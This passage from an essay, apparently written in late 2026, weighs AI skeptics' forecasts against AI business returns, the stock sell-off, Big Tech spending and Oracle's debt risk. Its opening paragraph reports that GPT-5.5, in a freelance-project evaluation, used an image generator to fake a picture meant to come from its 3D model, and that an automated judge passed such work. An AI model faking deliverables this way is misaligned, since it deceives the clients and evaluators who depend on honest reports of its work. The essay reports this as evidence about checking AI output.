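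Companies want to make checking cheaper by using AI, but AI can pass work that people reject. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the freelance projects and tuned it to match human judges on older AI models. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. Catching this required opening the 3D model and looking at it, which the automated judge could not do reliably.

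Lean, by contrast, rejects any proof with an invalid step, however convincing the step looks, so an AI can fail thousands of times before finding a proof without making the result less trustworthy.

### Are businesses making money from AI?

The other study Lockett relies on is *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project that became famous for the claim that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. The report draws on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organizations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. These methods are a reasonable way to learn what managers find difficult, but they did not produce a random sample of businesses, and the researchers did not audit anyone's profits.

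Most of the 95% were organizations that had never run a pilot. For AI tools built for a specific business task, the report found that 60% of organizations had looked into one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into full use with a marked, lasting benefit. About a quarter of those that ran a pilot had therefore succeeded. General chatbots did better, with about 40% of organizations deploying them. The authors mainly blamed tools that didn't learn from feedback or fit into how people worked, which are serious problems that fixing hallucinations would not solve.

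McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, is less bleak but not encouraging. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Even a small effect counts, yet most companies didn't report one. But the share can hide growth, because a company whose gain rose from 1% of profit to 10% counts once in both years. The survey also predates the models released that autumn. Even so, AI got much better over the year without a larger share of companies reporting an effect on profit, so Lockett was more accurate about business returns than about the technology.

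Time savings can easily fail to raise profits. If AI makes a programmer 20% faster at tasks that fill a third of the week, it frees up less than three hours. The company gains only if it uses those hours to sell more or hire fewer people, and rivals with the same tools may force it to pass the savings on to customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, so their customers clearly expect some benefit, but a company can pay for a tool for years before it knows whether the tool pays for itself.

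The futurist Amy Webb told Fortune (2026) in August that very few companies could show a measurable change within the next two quarters, and she expected a reckoning as early as 2027. Webb was worried about cost, because AI is cheap to try but the bills grow quickly. For a worker paid $50 an hour, the 26 minutes saved in the example above are worth about $22. Fable 5.2 at its highest setting costs $26.54 per task, so the company would lose money even though the AI made the work faster.

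## Has the AI bubble burst, and how did other skeptics do?

The AI bubble had not burst by early December 2026, although shares in several of the companies most exposed to AI had fallen by about half. The biggest technology companies were still increasing their spending. Gary Marcus had predicted that a collapse would come much earlier. Ed Zitron's looser deadline, February 2027, was close, and most of the events he was waiting for had not happened.

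### What would count as a burst?

The AI bubble can fairly be said to have burst if the main AI shares fall by at least half and stay down for a year, if the big technology companies cut their capital expenditure, or if OpenAI or Anthropic tries to raise money and fails. The first test requires a full year because technology shares often plunge and quickly recover. After the dot-com peak in March 2000, by contrast, the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value and took 15 years to return to its peak.

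### How far have share prices fallen?

In August 2025, the MIT report's 95% figure and a hiring freeze at Meta prompted many articles about a bubble, and AI shares fell for several days. The S&P 500 reached a new record before the month ended. Technology shares fell again early in 2026. Software companies did especially badly, partly because investors feared that customers would use AI instead of buying their programs. That fear is nearly the opposite of Lockett's complaint that AI doesn't work well enough. Prices recovered again, and the S&P 500 peaked on October 6. In mid-October it was near 7,731, about 1% below that peak.

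The next fall was much worse. Data-center and cloud shares were already sliding by then, after a downgrade by the bank Barclays and a warning from the research firm Gartner, according to *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (Kobie, 2026). Between October 6 and November 20, the S&P 500 fell 11.6%, the Nasdaq fell 17.9% and Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, fell 47.5%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

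*Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026) compared the recent share price falls of seven technology companies with the same companies' falls in 2000. They had dropped by an average of 51% from their highs, against 52% by the end of 2000. Oracle did worse this time (60% against 37%) and Cisco did better (30% against 52%). The seven all survived the dot-com era, so they aren't a fair sample of today's AI companies, but the resemblance is striking. The dot-com crash got worse after 2000, though, with a recession and another fall in share prices in 2001.

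Doubts about AI's profits were not the only cause. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) also pointed to the midterm elections, in which candidates who wanted to slow data-center construction won. Nvidia also had a scandal over how some of its most advanced chips reached China, for which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faces scrutiny. Its shares lost more than 25% after the scandal broke in early November, but they were down 47.5% in total, so they must already have lost nearly 30% (0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525). The scandal can't explain all of the later fall either, because on November 20, when Nvidia dropped 13.8%, two other chipmakers, Advanced Micro Devices and Micron, dropped 13.3% and 13.9%.

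The S&P 500 has since recovered part of the loss, rising from 6,910 on November 20 to 7,404 on December 1, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). It closed at about 7,302 on December 4, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026). That is around 7% below the October peak but about 14% above its level during the August 2025 scare. Anyone who sold an index fund that summer to avoid the crash has done worse than someone who kept it.

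The December 4 drop fits Lockett's argument best, because it followed news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that, with an hour of trading left, Nvidia was down 8.1% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was down 12%. In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank, an early OpenAI investor, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day. Yet more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, so investors were selling AI stocks rather than leaving the stock market.

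The fall is therefore deep enough to count for Oracle, and nearly deep enough for Nvidia at its November price. Whether it lasts won't be clear until late 2027.

### Are companies cutting back on AI?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, up from the roughly $640 billion they expected when the year began. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. The companies' early comments suggest they will spend even more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

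These plans date from October, before the worst of the sell-off, and the companies now have less spare cash to fund them. Their combined free cash flow (the cash left from running the business after capital expenditure) was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. It was negative in the third quarter for Amazon, Google and Meta. The companies can keep spending by borrowing or drawing on savings, but a chief executive who has to borrow for the next data center will pay more attention to a falling share price.

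Chip sales figures are slightly more recent. In November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. It expects about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Forecasts $130 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Revenue, Plus or Minus 3%* (2026). That would be 12% growth, but the next quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. The weekly increase will probably be larger than that, because Nvidia beat the midpoint of its last forecast by 7%.

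Nvidia also invests in the AI industry, so its sales are imperfect evidence of demand. If a chip company finances its own customers, some of its revenue is its own money coming back. In *The AI Bubble*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argues that questionable financing deals arranged by Huang have supported the AI economy, and he doubts they will continue now that regulators are looking at them. But the big four's spending alone is large enough to show that most of the demand for chips is real, though it is unclear whether those companies will earn the money back.

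Funding hasn't failed either. Anthropic went ahead with its record share listing in November despite having reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). As in 2025, most of that loss did not come from running the business. The shares fell 9.1% on their second day, to $88.30, but were still above the $83 offer price. OpenAI is having a harder time. *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had still not closed its scaled-back funding round in early December. If that round collapsed, it would count as a burst under the third test.

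### Why is Oracle the weak point?

Oracle is building data centers for OpenAI with borrowed money. In July 2026, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, one step above junk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). According to *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026), S&P did so because about half of the $638 billion that customers have contracted to pay Oracle is due from OpenAI, and because it expects Oracle's cash deficit to reach about $42 billion in the company's 2027 fiscal year, nearly double the earlier forecast.

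OpenAI's half is about $319 billion, or nine times its 2026 revenue. If OpenAI paid late, Oracle would still owe its own lenders, landlords and suppliers in full. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon have much higher credit ratings and other profitable businesses to fall back on.

Investors have noticed. The annual price of insuring Oracle's debt against default was about 3% of the amount insured in mid-November, up from under 0.6% a year earlier, according to Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, a common assumption, the price can be turned into a rough probability:

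chance of default per year = 3% ÷ 60% = 5%

chance of default within five years = 1 − 0.95^5 = 23%

The same calculation a year earlier would have given about 5% over five years. These figures overstate the true risk, because sellers of the insurance charge extra for taking it on. Dubitsky has been warning about Oracle since December 2025 and thinks its rating should be about six steps lower. Even so, the fivefold rise in the price of insurance is the clearest sign that some investors now take the possibility of an OpenAI failure seriously.

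Ken Griffin, who founded the hedge fund Citadel, said in October 2026 that investors were "almost certainly" in a bubble. His view deserves some weight because he has made a fortune from markets, but it is a judgment about prices, not a forecast of when they will fall.

If they do, the direct damage to the US economy might be smaller than you might expect from the sums involved. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers has so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the stock market boom, the gain is about 0.6%. A halt to construction alone would therefore reduce GDP only slightly. But Furman's estimate doesn't include the losses a crash could cause, and Baker points out that pension funds and insurers have put a lot of money into AI companies.

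### How can a useful technology be in a bubble?

A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn for decades, so it can be far too high even if the product is excellent. A standard formula for a company with steadily growing profits is:

price = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

If investors want a return of 8% a year and expect profits to grow by 6% a year forever, they will pay 50 times next year's profit for a company's shares. If they lower the expected growth to 5%, they will pay only 33 times, and the share price falls by a third even though profits are still growing. A rise in the required return from 8% to 9% has the same effect, which is one reason AI shares are vulnerable now. The Federal Reserve is widely expected to raise interest rates in December, and the US government already pays about 5% on ten-year loans.

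Companies can also invest more in a useful product than it earns back. Google says about 65% of its technical spending goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centers, which last between seven and 40 years. If the other three companies split their spending the same way, and the buildings last 20 years on average, the roughly $730 billion the four are spending in 2026 will add about $92 billion a year to their costs, before electricity. Spending $1 trillion in 2027 would add another $126 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together are taking in about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter pace. The cloud companies have many other customers and use much of the computing themselves, so they don't have to earn it all back from two labs. But AI revenue has to keep growing very quickly for several years to justify the spending they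 have already planned.

In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026), who invests in young technology companies, argues that spending on data centers has reached unsustainable levels while AI itself is improving faster than most people realize. He has an obvious interest in the second claim, but the results in mathematics and freelance work support it. Something similar happened in the dot-com crash, when Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value while online shopping kept growing.

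This is a problem for both sides in the argument over Lockett, because a crash would not show that AI had stopped improving, and a better model doesn't show that Nvidia or OpenAI is worth its price.

### How do Marcus, Zitron and Lockett compare?

| Author | Claim | Date made | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | GPT-4 will still hallucinate and make stupid errors | December 2022 | GPT-4's release | Right |
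| Marcus | The AI bubble will collapse in 2025 | August 2024 | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Marcus | The collapse is "days or weeks" away | August 2024 | End of 2024 at the latest | Wrong |
| Zitron | OpenAI and Anthropic will find it "nigh-on impossible" to go public | August 2025 | None | Wrong about Anthropic; OpenAI has not tried yet |
| Zitron | The industry will have truly collapsed by about February 2027 | August 2025 | February 2027 | Open, but unlikely |
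| Lockett | AI has hit a dead end | By early 2025 | None needed | Wrong |
| Lockett | OpenAI's operating costs will rise by $24.1 billion in 2025 | October 2025 | End of 2025 | Close: they rose by $21.5 billion |
| Lockett | OpenAI is "screwed" | October 2025 | None | Unresolved |

Marcus argues that language models can't reason reliably, so businesses will be disappointed and investors will give up. His best prediction was that each new generation of models would still hallucinate. He made it about GPT-4 before that model came out, and it still holds in late 2026, after four years and hundreds of billions of dollars of spending.

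Marcus's worst call was about timing. In *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*, he wrote that he had just sent Wired an essay predicting a collapse in 2025 and already regretted it, because he now expected the collapse much sooner. Two months later, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. He did allow that generative AI would survive a crash. But he couldn't tell from a model's error rate when investors would lose patience, and his record on the models' flaws made him too confident about the timing.

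When Elon Musk reposted a meme mocking Marcus's 2022 essay on deep learning "hitting a wall", Marcus replied that his point still held completely, because reliability was "still a dream". He was right that models are still unreliable, but they have become far more capable, so his reply is a weak answer to people who took the wall to mean that models would stop getting more capable.

Zitron works from company accounts, and his numbers are better than Lockett's. In August 2025, he estimated in *AI Bubble 2027* that OpenAI had earned about $5.26 billion so far that year, including a reported $1 billion in July. The press later reported $4.3 billion for the first half, which with July's $1 billion makes $5.3 billion. Lockett, writing two months after Zitron, could have avoided his mistake by assuming that OpenAI would repeat July's result for the rest of the year. That would have given him more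 than $10 billion for the year, but he used $8.6 billion.

Zitron's best forecast was about Oracle. In the same post he warned that OpenAI was supposed to pay Oracle $30 billion a year by 2028 and would struggle to find the money. Eleven months later, S&P downgraded Oracle and gave its dependence on OpenAI as one reason.

The February 2027 date is less firm than the post's title suggests. It comes from an investor's estimate that AI companies would use up the available venture capital in six quarters, and Zitron said he was not writing a strict timeline. Shortly before saying this, he had called the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid AI progress, cowards for not committing to their predictions. The estimate failed because venture capital was not the only source of money. Anthropic turned instead to the stock market, an option Zitron had all but ruled out.

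Zitron listed the events he thought would have to happen first, which makes his predictions easier to check than most pundits'. He expected Nvidia's growth to slow, a big technology company to stop its spending, and a leading lab and CoreWeave to fail. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the past year, the spending is at a record high, both labs are still operating, and CoreWeave is still in business, although its shares had lost 45% for the year by late November. He also expected investors to start demanding proof that the spending pays off, and this autumn they did. In 2026 he has put more emphasis on OpenAI's computing commitments, which is a stronger argument than the one about venture capital because OpenAI has to pay those bills regardless of investor sentiment.

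Like Marcus, Lockett says that errors stop AI from being worth much to businesses, and like Zitron, he says that OpenAI's costs are growing too quickly for its revenue. Between his two main posts, he moved from the first argument to the second, which is stronger. He is less careful with accounts than Zitron, but he avoided Marcus's worst mistake because neither of his headline claims gave a date for the crash. He therefore hasn't been wrong about the timing, but he can't take credit for the timing of this autumn's fall either.
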